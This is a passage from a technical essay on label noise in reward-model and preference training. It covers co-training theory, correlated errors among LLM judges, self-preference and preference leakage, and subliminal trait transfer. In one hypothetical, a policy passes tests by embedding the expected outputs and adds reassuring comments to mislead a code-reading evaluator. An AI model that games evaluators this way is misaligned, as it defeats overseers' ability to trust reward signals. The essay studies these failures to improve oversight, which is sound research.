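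Burns and colleagues had proposed an extra loss that encouraged the student to make confident predictions. On the original dataset, it helped in six combinations and hurt in six. Le and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal representations move far from those of the pretrained model, which makes it harder for the student to learn patterns peculiar to one set of labels. In the HelpSteer3 example, ANCHOR raised the student's lead over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points on the dataset where the lead had been small. On that same dataset, however, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 2.6 points below its teacher, while the plain student had roughly matched its teacher.

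These experiments don't isolate systematic errors such as a preference for length. Each teacher was trained on labels from the same dataset later used to test the student, so reproducing a bias in those labels would count as accuracy. In one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, a language model supplied the labels.

### What counts as a small change to a preference pair

Slightly shifting a photograph or changing its color usually doesn't change the correct label. Similarly, several kinds of changes to a preference pair shouldn't affect which answer is better, and each can reveal different errors.

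| Change | What stays the same | Errors it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping the order of the answers | The prompt and both answers | Favoring whichever answer comes first |
| Rewording the prompt | Both answers | Reacting to particular words in the prompt |
| Rewording the answers at similar length | Their meaning and approximate length | Favoring particular phrases |
| Applying dropout or repeating the judgment | The whole pair | Unstable judgments on close pairs |

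Swapping the order of the answers works well because position bias depends on that order. Suppose answer B should have a lead of 0.1 in log-odds, but a prompted judge adds 0.3 to whichever answer comes first. With A first, A wins by 0.2. With B first, B wins by 0.4. Averaging the two judgments gives B its correct lead of 0.1. A reward model that scores each answer separately has no position bias to correct, because its input contains only one answer at a time.

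None of the changes in the table alters length much. In the earlier example, answer A is slightly worse (q = −0.4) but much longer (l = 2), and the evaluator gives it a lead of 0.6. If rewording changes the length gap by at most 0.2, the lead stays between 0.5 and 0.7. The label would change only if the length gap fell below 0.8, so every reworded version gets the same wrong label. A consistent student can fit all of these labels and keep the error.

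The same calculation works for the whole pool, where the evaluator mislabels 14.8 percent of pairs if quality and length have equal spreads. If neighbors are pairs with the same quality gap and length gaps that differ by at most 0.2 standard deviations, the mislabeled pairs and their neighbors together make up 18.6 percent of the pool, about 1.26 times the mislabeled share. Wei and colleagues require a factor of 3, which would mean letting length gaps differ by about 1.25 standard deviations.

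Changes that large could still be legitimate, since the theory only requires that the same answer remain the better one. Lang and colleagues used a similar approach to find correctly labeled neighbors of mislabeled movie reviews. They had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include "incredible" or "horrible", whichever matched the review's true sentiment. This changed the feature that had caused the rule's error but preserved the opinion. The equivalent for length would be to shorten the longer answer, or lengthen the shorter one, without changing its quality. But a developer would first have to suspect that length was the problem, and would then need a reliable way to check that quality had stayed the same.

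### Consistency across repeated judgments

*ConsistRM* trains evaluators that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. For each pair, the model makes eight judgments, each scored −1 if it favors answer A and +1 if it favors answer B. The method adds their average to the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If five of the eight current judgments favor A, their average is −0.25. If three of four earlier labels favored B, their average is +0.5, so the sum is +0.25 and the new label is still B. The model receives a reward for judgments that match the label, and a small bonus if the critique also closely resembles the others in meaning.

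The paper reports an average gain of 1.5 percent over reinforcement learning on the dataset's human labels. Its comparison of four base models shows gains of 1.0 to 1.6 points, with an average of about 1.3. Removing the stored labels from an 8-billion-parameter model cut its average score from 73.5 to 70.4 percent.

The evaluators also became less sensitive to answer order. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B on RewardBench. The stricter test counts a judgment as correct only if it is right in both orders.

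| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Correct in both orders (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.6 | 69.7 | 8.9 |
| Human labels | 80.0 | 71.4 | 8.6 |
| ConsistRM | 80.3 | 74.2 | 6.1 |

This improvement is somewhat surprising, because ConsistRM compares repeated judgments of the same input during training, not judgments across the two orders. It can therefore directly reduce only errors that vary between attempts or rounds, not a steady preference for longer answers.

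During training, the pseudo-labels' agreement with human labels rose from 80.3 to 91.5 percent. Excluding the wrong pseudo-labels barely changed the final score, which went from 73.5 to 73.3 percent. The evaluator had therefore corrected many of its early mistakes without training directly on human labels. However, the developers did use human labels to select the data before training, removing every pair on which the model had matched the human label in all eight attempts.

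### Consistency under rewording

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses rewording to decide how much each training pair should count. A small network gives every pair a weight, and the policy makes a trial DPO update with these weights. The method then rewords some prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, leaving both answers unchanged. If the updated policy gives one answer a probability of at least 60 percent under the original prompt, it should prefer the same answer under the reworded one. The method adjusts the weighting network to improve this agreement, then updates the policy with the new weights.

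Qu and colleagues tested the method on preference data with 20, 30 or 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 compared the trained policy's answers with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO. On summaries, the method won 61 to 62 percent of comparisons at all three noise levels. On dialogue, with 30 percent of labels flipped, it won 74.0 percent and lost 13.3 percent; with 40 percent flipped, it won 40.6 percent and lost 16.6 percent. The rest were ties. In most settings, the method roughly matched or beat a version that adjusted the weights using a few hundred carefully checked preference pairs.

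With 20 percent of the summary labels flipped, the method gave pairs with their original label an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40 percent of the dialogue labels flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups.

Consistency under rewording is a weak sign that a judgment is correct. Qu and colleagues measured this on dialogue with a policy trained on the unflipped labels. Among judgments that passed the 60 percent threshold, 97.2 percent stayed the same after rewording, but only 75.6 percent matched the human label. Since 24.4 percent disagreed with the human label and only 2.8 percent changed, at least 21.6 percent were consistent but wrong by that standard. For summaries, the minimum is 11.4 percent. Some of these disagreements may reflect mistakes in the human labels.

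Rewording only the prompt doesn't change the difference in length between the two answers, so it can't reveal a preference for length. The weights could even strengthen such a preference. They mostly rise with the policy's agreement with the recorded label, which helps when wrong labels are random flips that contradict what the policy has learned from the rest of the data. But if the policy has learned from a biased evaluator to favor long answers, correct labels for shorter answers will look like flips and get low weights, while wrong labels for longer answers will get high weights. The experiments included only random flips, so they do not show how large this effect would be.

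## Independent views and what co-training requires

Rewording a prompt can't expose a reward model's preference for longer responses, but a different kind of information about the same pair might. Co-training uses this idea by having two learners see different parts of each example and label data for each other. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey the theory of the field and find that most of its assumptions amount to saying that similar examples share a label, with co-training's assumption a notable exception. They also warn that unlabeled data can make a learner worse when its assumptions fail.

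### Two descriptions of a web page

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to find the home pages of university courses. The words on a page are one source of evidence, which they call a view. The words in links to the page are a second view, and someone else usually wrote them.

Their analysis has three premises. Every example has two parts, x₁ and x₂, here the page text and the link text. Each part is sufficient to determine the label, so some rule f₁ for page text and some rule f₂ for link text satisfy

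f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = true label

on every example that can occur. Finally, the parts are conditionally independent:

P(x₁ | x₂, label) = P(x₁ | label)

Once we know that a page is a course home page, the links to it tell us nothing more about the words on it.

If each view is sufficient to determine a page's label, unlabeled pages are useful even when the views aren't independent. Two pages with identical text must have the same label, even if different links lead to them. A third page with the same link text as one of them must share that label too. Pages connected in this way form a chain, and one true label determines the label of every page in it. If the views are also independent, the chains merge into two given enough unlabeled pages, one for course pages and one for the rest.

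Blum and Mitchell tested the idea on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, 22 percent of them course home pages. They set aside a quarter of the pages for testing. Starting with 12 labeled pages, they trained one simple classifier on page text and another on link text. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier scored a pool of 75 unlabeled pages. It labeled the one page it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely, and these joined the training set for both classifiers. The table gives error rates averaged over five random splits of the data.

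| Classifier | Error with 12 labeled pages (%) | Error after co-training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page text | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Link text | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Both combined | 11.1 | 5.0 |

Co-training halved the error of the page classifier but barely helped the link classifier, possibly because links contain so few words. The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of page. It also mixes co-training with self-training, since each classifier learned from its own pseudo-labels as well as the other's. Wang and Zhou (2017) note in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that many later algorithms train each learner only on the true labels and the other learner's pseudo-labels, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

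### How a systematic error becomes random

Under Blum and Mitchell's theorem, an algorithm can learn a rule for link text to any desired accuracy from unlabeled pages and a rule for page text that does slightly better than chance. The two views must be independent given the label, and the right rule for link text must be of a kind that an algorithm can learn even when some labels are randomly flipped.

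Let p be the share of all pages that are course pages, c the share of all pages that the rule marks as course pages, and q the share of marked pages that are in fact course pages. The rule counts as "slightly better than chance" if c is not negligible and q exceeds p by a non-negligible margin.

Blum and Mitchell give the word "handouts" as an example of such a rule. Suppose it appears on 10 percent of pages, and 44 percent of those are course pages, twice the overall rate of 22 percent. The rule labels a page as a course page if the word appears and as a non-course page otherwise. It misses 80 percent of course pages and wrongly labels about 7 percent of the others as course pages. It is wrong on 23 percent of all pages, which is worse than labeling every page as a non-course page.

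The labels are still useful. Write α for the share of course pages that the rule misses and β for the share of other pages that it wrongly marks. Blum and Mitchell show that

α + β = 1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

and that learning is possible whenever this sum is below 1. In the example it is 0.87.

The rule's mistakes are systematic, since it misses every course page without the word "handouts". A student trained on the page text would learn to rely on that word, but a student trained only on link text has no access to it. Under conditional independence, the links to course pages have the same distribution whether or not the pages contain "handouts", so a course page has the same 80 percent chance of a wrong label whatever its links contain. For this student, the errors are random flips at a fixed rate for each class, the kind of noise that Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct.

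Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends on the student as well as the teacher. Wrong labels that depend on answer length are systematic for any student that can detect length. If a student's information about the pair were independent of length given which answer is better, the same wrong labels would be noise and would average out.

Averaging out label errors takes a lot of data when the starting rule is weak. Blum and Mitchell even out the two error rates by flipping some of the "no" labels at random, which in this example leaves an error rate of about 46 percent in both classes. The student then needs about 180 times as many examples as it would with clean labels, by Angluin and Laird's formula. This is practical for web pages, and perhaps for model-written answers, because the examples need no human labels.

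Blum and Mitchell had doubts about the independence premise. They found it "somewhat plausible" because different people write pages and the links to them, but they remark that their own theorem can be taken to show why it is "not really so plausible after all". If the premise held, a weak initial predictor and many unlabeled pages would yield a nearly perfect classifier, which is a great deal to get from so little information. The premise can also fail in obvious ways. For example, a link that mentions databases will usually lead to a course page that mentions databases, so the link text gives information about the page text even when we know that the page belongs to a course.

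### From disagreement to a bound on error

Independence would also let a developer estimate accuracy without labels. In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a limit on each learner's error that depends only on how often the two learners disagree. For two balanced classes, learners that are equally accurate on both, and a large sample, it is

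error ≤ D / (1 − 2D)

where D is the share of unlabeled cases on which they disagree.

Among the cases that learner 2 puts in a given class, the learners disagree whenever learner 2 is right and learner 1 is wrong. Because the views are independent given the label, the probability of this is the accuracy of learner 2 times the error of learner 1. The disagreement rate D is at least this product, so the error of learner 1 is at most D divided by the accuracy of learner 2. That accuracy is unknown, but Dasgupta and colleagues show that it is at least the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, or 1 − 2D.

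If two independent learners are each right 95 percent of the time, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of cases. The bound is then 0.095/0.81, or 11.7 percent, which is loose but informative compared with the true error of 5 percent.

The bound is much less informative for weaker learners. Two independent learners with 80 percent accuracy disagree on 32 percent of cases, which gives a bound of 89 percent. The bound drops below 50 percent only when the learners disagree on fewer than a quarter of cases. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2006) summarize the result more simply in *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, using the disagreement rate itself as the limit on error. In the balanced case, this is correct as long as both learners do better than guessing. Their disagreement rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates,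 and this is at least as large as either error rate. For the 80 percent learners, the limit is 32 percent.

Agreement between the two learners doesn't show whether both have the labels backwards. Two evaluators that always preferred the worse answer would agree perfectly, so the theorem still requires a few true labels to rule this out.

The theorem also covers learners that leave some examples unlabeled, and it then bounds their error on the examples they do label. This gives a different justification for training only on confident labels. A confidence threshold normally relies on the teacher's probabilities being calibrated, whereas here a learner with independent information provides the check.

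The formula depends on that independence. If two learners with 80 percent accuracy make identical mistakes, they never disagree, so D is zero and the formula gives an error of zero when the true error is 20 percent. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is "at best only approximately true in practice".

### What agreement between evaluators is worth

A common use of two evaluators is to keep only the labels on which they agree. The value of this filter depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose each evaluator is wrong on a share e of pairs, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when a mistake by one evaluator makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 when they always make the same mistakes. Then

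P(both wrong) = e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

P(both right) = (1 − e)² + ρ · e(1 − e)

The table applies these formulas to two evaluators that are each 80 percent accurate, so the true error of either one is 20 percent in every row. The last column gives the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues on that error.

| Error correlation | Pairs on which they agree (%) | Wrong labels among those pairs (%) | Bound from disagreement (%) |
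| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68 | 5.9 | 88.9 |
| 0.25 | 76 | 10.5 | 46.2 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| 0.75 | 92 | 17.4 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 20.0 | 0 |

If the errors are independent, the filter removes about a third of the pairs and cuts the share of wrong labels from 20 to 5.9 percent. If their correlation is 0.5, it removes half as many pairs, and 14.3 percent of the remaining labels are wrong. If their correlation is 1, it removes no pairs, and the share of wrong labels stays at 20 percent.

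As the correlation rises, the agreed labels get worse, even though the evaluators agree more often and the bound shrinks. Once the correlation passes about 0.55, the bound is lower than the true error. A developer who saw two evaluators agree on 92 percent of pairs, and assumed they were independent and equally accurate, would estimate that each was about 96 percent accurate. But two evaluators that were each 80 percent accurate, with a correlation of 0.75, would agree just as often.

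A modest number of trusted labels can distinguish these two cases, which unlabeled data can't do. On 500 labeled pairs, two evaluators with 80 percent accuracy should both be wrong on about 20 pairs if their errors are independent and about 60 if the correlation is 0.5. *Multi-view learning with dependent views*, a study of text classification, finds that the correlation between the initial classifiers' errors is a good indicator of how much co-training will help. It recommends this kind of measurement because there is no practical way to measure the dependence between two sets of features directly.

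### Weaker conditions than independence

Because full independence is so unlikely, later work looked for weaker conditions that would still let co-training succeed. Abney's *Bootstrapping* (2002) replaced independence with weak dependence. Muslea and colleagues report that disagreement still limits the error under this condition, but complain that Abney doesn't explain intuitively what weak dependence means in practice.

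A definition in a paper from 2004 by Balcan, Blum and Yang, *Co-Training and Expansion*, makes it easier to interpret. Consider only the positive examples, such as pairs in which answer A is better. Let S₁ be any group of them defined by the first view and S₂ any group defined by the second. Weak dependence requires

P(S₂ | S₁) ≥ α · P(S₂)

for some fixed α above zero. No combination of the two views may be too much rarer than it would be under independence. If α is 0.2, every combination must be at least a fifth as common.

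This lets a learner generalize from a small, unrepresentative group. Suppose the first learner is confident about a few positive examples, and the second learner trains on them until it misses at most 1 percent of such cases. It then misses at most 1/α percent of all positive examples, or 5 percent when α is 0.2.

The quality-and-length example shows how the condition can fail. After the policy's shift, the shorter answer is better in half of all pairs, but more than 99 percent of the evaluator's confident labels favor the longer answer. If the second learner's view also includes length, pairs where the better answer is shorter form a group in that view that is almost absent from the confident labels. α must then be below about 0.02, which weakens the guarantee from 5 percent to a useless 50 percent or worse.

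Balcan and colleagues showed that a still weaker condition, expansion, is enough if co-training runs for many rounds. It requires

P(exactly one learner is confident) ≥ ε · min[P(both are confident), P(neither is)]

for every pair of confident groups that could arise. There must always be some examples on which one learner can teach the other. Wei and colleagues' condition for a student to correct its teacher has the same name and a similar role, with small changes to an example in place of a second view.

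For instance, suppose the examples form many clusters in each view, and each cluster in the first view overlaps with just three in the second. The views are far from independent, because knowing an example's cluster in the first view narrows its cluster in the second to three possibilities. They aren't weakly dependent either, since most combinations of clusters never occur. But co-training can still spread the label from one example to its cluster, then to the three clusters that overlap with it, then to the clusters that overlap with those. If the overlaps connect the clusters well enough, the labels reach the whole class after enough rounds.

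This weaker condition on the data comes with a strong condition on the learners, which must never be "confident but wrong". Evaluators of preference pairs don't meet this condition. Balcan and colleagues also analyzed, less formally, the case where a small share η of the links between clusters connects examples with different labels. Early in training, each time the number of correctly labeled positive examples doubles, the number of negative examples wrongly labeled as positive also doubles, and some new ones are added.

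Suppose the learners start with 1 percent of the positive examples, no negative ones, and η = 1 percent. After six doublings they have labeled 64 percent of the positive examples and wrongly labeled about 2 percent of the negative ones. At that point the positive examples are running out, but the wrong labels can keep doubling. With balanced classes, overall accuracy rises until the two percentages add up to 100 and then falls.

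Simulations with η at 10, 1 and 0.1 percent showed the same rise and fall. Plain self-rewarding showed a similar pattern in the CREAM experiments. Using two views does not prevent amplification if one view can pass its confident errors to the other.

Wang and Zhou drop the requirement of two views altogether. What matters in their analysis is that the two learners disagree enough at the start. If their initial error rates are e₁ and e₂, the disagreement must exceed the larger of

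e₁ + e₂/2 and e₂ + e₁/2

before their theorem can promise an improvement. The reasoning is that disagreement measures what one learner might teach the other, and the teacher's own errors have to come off that amount. Different views, different algorithms or different settings of one algorithm can all supply the disagreement.

To meet the threshold, two learners that are each wrong 20 percent of the time must disagree on more than 30 percent of cases. They disagree on 32 percent if their errors are independent, but on only 29 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Co-training may still work below the threshold, but this theorem no longer supports it.

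Wang and Zhou want high disagreement between the learners, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues treat low disagreement as a sign of accuracy. The two results apply to different stages. Disagreement at the start gives the learners something to learn from each other, and if they remain independent, agreement at the end is evidence that both are right. But co-training itself makes the learners more alike. Wang and Zhou prove that the learners' error rates and disagreement eventually level off. When little disagreement is left, they write, co-training degenerates into self-training, and continuing risks making both learners worse. They cite experiments on language tasks in which this happened.

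Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) tested what happens when the views are not independent. They built a family of text classification problems in which they could vary both the correlation between the views and the share of examples on which the views pointed to different labels. The semi-supervised methods then in use did not perform well across the whole range. Co-EMT, in which a person also labels selected examples, did better, and Muslea and colleagues suggest that these labels made up for the correlation between the views.

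### What could serve as two views of a preference pair

Blum and Mitchell expected co-training to suit problems with several sensors. For example, a program could learn to find the US president in television broadcasts by using one learner to recognize the face and another to recognize the voice. A preference pair has no such obvious division, because its prompt and two answers are all text.

Two reward models that read this text have different weights but only one view. Blum and Mitchell note that unlabeled data may give no useful information in the extreme case where x₁ and x₂ are always identical. The two models can still make different mistakes, and Wang and Zhou's analysis allows for some benefit if they differ enough. How much the errors of language models differ has to be measured. But both models have access to length, formatting and tone, so either one can learn the other's errors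 about them, just as the student that reads the page text learns to look for "handouts".

Splitting the text is an obvious way to create two views. According to Muslea and colleagues, an arbitrary split of the words into two sets can work for classifying documents by their vocabulary, because documents contain many redundant clues. Splitting is less promising for preference pairs. An evaluator that reads only the first half of each answer may miss the mistake that decides the comparison, so its view isn't sufficient. And if one answer is twice as long as the other, its halves are also twice as long as the other's, so both evaluators still see the length difference that misleads them.

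A better source of a second view is information that isn't in the answers at all.

| Added information | What it can decide | How its errors could match those of a text reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results of running code | Whether a program works on the tests | Plausible programs may fail only in cases that the tests omit |
| Retrieved sources | Whether factual claims have support | The sources may repeat a popular error that the evaluator learned in pretraining |
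| A reference answer | Whether the final answer is right | The same model may have written the reference |

None of these sources is sufficient for the whole preference. Test results don't show whether an explanation is clear, and a reference answer doesn't settle which of two correct essays is better. Muslea and colleagues call a view weak if a learner can use it to learn only a broader or narrower distinction than the one needed. The sender of an email, for instance, may be enough to tell work mail from personal mail but not to choose the right folder. Muslea and colleagues use weak views to break ties and to find cases where both of the other learners are probably wrong, but not to fully replace either.

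Tests can be useful even if they label only some pairs. Suppose they label a pair only when exactly one of the two programs passes, and are right in 95 percent of those cases. If an evaluator that reads the code is right in 80 percent of them, and the errors are independent, the label is wrong in only 1.3 percent of the cases where they agree. A developer could also train the evaluator on the test labels. If test errors are unrelated to length, the longer program wins only as often as it works better, so the test labels provide evidence against the evaluator's bias toward longer programs that its own labels cannot.

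The separation is weaker if a single evaluator reads the test results and the answers together. The evaluator can still choose the longer program when both pass, or when it gives the tests too little weight. A developer who wants two views has to keep the two kinds of information separate until each evaluator has made its judgment.

Preference pairs also violate co-training's sufficiency assumption, which requires a single right label for every example, because people often disagree about which answer is better. A developer can define the right label as the majority's choice, but even a perfect evaluator will then disagree with many individual votes.

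The other problem is that close pairs are hard for every evaluator. Suppose one evaluator scores the difference between two answers as q + 0.5l, as before, and another scores it as q + 0.5m, where m is the difference in some unrelated feature, such as formatting. If q, l and m are independent with equal spreads, each evaluator mislabels 14.8 percent of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2.2 percent of pairs. Instead, both are wrong on 4.5 percent, a correlation of about 0.19, even though l and m are independent. This happens because both tend to err when q is near zero, and knowing which answer is better doesn't tell us how much better it is.

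Agreement between these evaluators still makes a label more reliable. The label is wrong in 5.7 percent of the pairs on which they agree, compared with 14.8 percent for either evaluator alone.

Independence depends on the answers as well as the evaluators, so training the policy can destroy it. Suppose 2 percent of a policy's early programs pass the tests only because they contain the expected outputs, and 10 percent have reassuring comments that mislead the evaluator that reads the code. If the two faults are unrelated, 0.2 percent of programs have both. Both evaluators approve these bad programs, so training on agreed labels favors them over other bad programs. As they become more common, the evaluators begin to make the same mistakes. An error correlation measured on the early programs would not reveal this, so a developer would have to measure it again on the current policy's output.

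## How far evaluators and policies share their errors

Agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence that a label is correct when their errors are correlated. Most evaluators and policies are language models trained on much of the same text, so their errors may overlap before any training on pseudo-labels.

A shared error occurs when two models are wrong on the same item. Shared errors matter when they occur more often than the models' accuracies alone would predict. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to pick its own answer over an equally good one. Either problem can occur without the other. A judge may make the same factual error as another company's policy without scoring that policy's style higher, or may score its own phrasing higher while making few factual errors.

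Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, adjusts agreement for accuracy:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. For equally accurate evaluators, k equals the error correlation ρ used earlier to calculate how much evidence their agreement provides.

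### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice.

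Such overlap matters when one model judges the other. Suppose an evaluator approves a policy's answer whenever it matches the evaluator's own, and is wrong on half of the questions the policy gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the evaluator approves 30 percent of the policy's wrong answers. If they instead chose at random among three wrong options, it would approve about 17 percent.

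Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of another model, the judge. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever the judge's answer was wrong.

The errors of more accurate models are more alike. According to the regression for HELM, when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 74 percent of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52 percent if each is one standard deviation less accurate. For Hugging Face, the figures are about 45 and 39 percent.

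The questions may explain part of this. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are closer to correct than others, so capable models may choose them independently. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, because accurate models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

These rates don't apply directly to preference labels. A preference pair has only one wrong label, so two evaluators that both mislabel a pair always agree. The relevant quantity is how often they mislabel the same pair, which error consistency measures.

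*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them.

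One of the two studies sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA, a measure of how similar models' errors are, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models in both studies date from before mid-2025. Current models are far more accurate, so their errors overlap more if the trend has continued.

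Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 percent to 41 percent. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher marks, but a judge that makes the same mistake as a model would mark the wrong answer as right even if it had no preference for a familiar style.

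Differences between models can also make pseudo-labels more useful. In 12 pairings of a small teacher with a larger student, across 15 tasks, students gained more from the teacher's labels when their mistakes were less like the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student. Some of the gain came from knowledge that training on true labels would not have brought out in the student. On test questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42 percent of the time.

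### Preference for one's own answers

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased towards them, or it may write better ones. To separate these explanations, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two models outside that group, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

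Each model then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, with each pair presented in both orders. Its self-preference score is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three had scores near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307. It chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229. It chose its own answer in 19.3 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2 percent. The quality of a model's answers did not predict its score.

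Seven of the 20 models were poor judges in general. They picked the clearly better of two answers less than 80 percent of the time, and four of them were close to chance. But the 13 better judges were also divided: six had scores above 0.08, four had scores below −0.08, and three were in between.

The baseline accounts for verdicts that change with answer order, but not for the judge's preference for features such as length. Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so the baseline should be about half the share of outside pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that rates long answers higher and also writes long answers could still get a positive score without favoring its own work as such. When a policy judges itself, the result is much the same, because it is still rewarded for features its answers already have.

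Training data can change a model's self-preference. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers from people, from one Llama model, or from several models. The fine-tuned models then judged pairs of news summaries. The table shows each judge's average preference for summaries by the original Llama model of the same size, minus its average preference for other summaries. Ranges show how the result varied with the size of the models that wrote the training answers.

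| Source of the fine-tuning answers | 8B judge | 70B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One Llama model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Training on human answers reduced the bias most, but the smaller judge may have lost its ability to judge along with its bias, because it then gave every source's summaries an almost exactly even chance of winning. The experiment also did not hold quality fixed. Each fine-tuned judge rated summaries by the model it was fine-tuned from, not its own, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can weaken a judge's preference for that earlier model.

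### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor another model trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each as both teacher and judge. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. They then compared the resulting student models in pairs on the public prompt sets Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the two students' teachers as judges.

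Their leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let W be a student's win rate under its own teacher and M the average of its win rates under the two teachers. The score is the average, over both students, of

(W − M) / M

If each student wins 60 percent of comparisons under its own teacher and 40 percent under the other's, M is 50 percent and the score is 20 percent.

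For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. The last column shows the win rates each score implies for two evenly matched students, first under the related judge and then under the other judge.

| Relation between writer and judge | Leakage score (%) | Equivalent win rates (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6 | 62 and 38 |
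| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3 | 60 and 40 |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3 | 61 and 39 |
| Same series | 8.9 | 54 and 46 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 | 51 and 49 |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a fresh copy of Mistral, and the bias barely shrank. The small score in the last row is harder to interpret because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker models, and a judge that chooses partly at random can't favor any model as strongly.

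The students of GPT-4o and Llama had a leakage score of −0.1 percent, even though each teacher judged its own student. The judges could still have been biased, because the score compares them with each other and any preference they share cancels out. For example, if both gave higher ratings to the same formatting, both could overrate the same student and the score would still be zero.

Style explains part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues later had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove distinctive style but keep the meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. A judge can favor its student's style without recognizing whose it is. The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task recognized which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time.

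The score was much lower, at 5.2 percent, when the teachers supplied preference labels instead of answers. This is equivalent to win rates of about 53 and 47 percent. The policy was first fine-tuned on human-written data and then trained with DPO on the teachers' labels. A label carries far less of a teacher's style than a full answer. But this was a single stage of training, and repeated rounds could move the policy further toward the judge's preferences.

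### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to the trait. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed every response that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining sequences became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, though it never saw the teacher's instruction.

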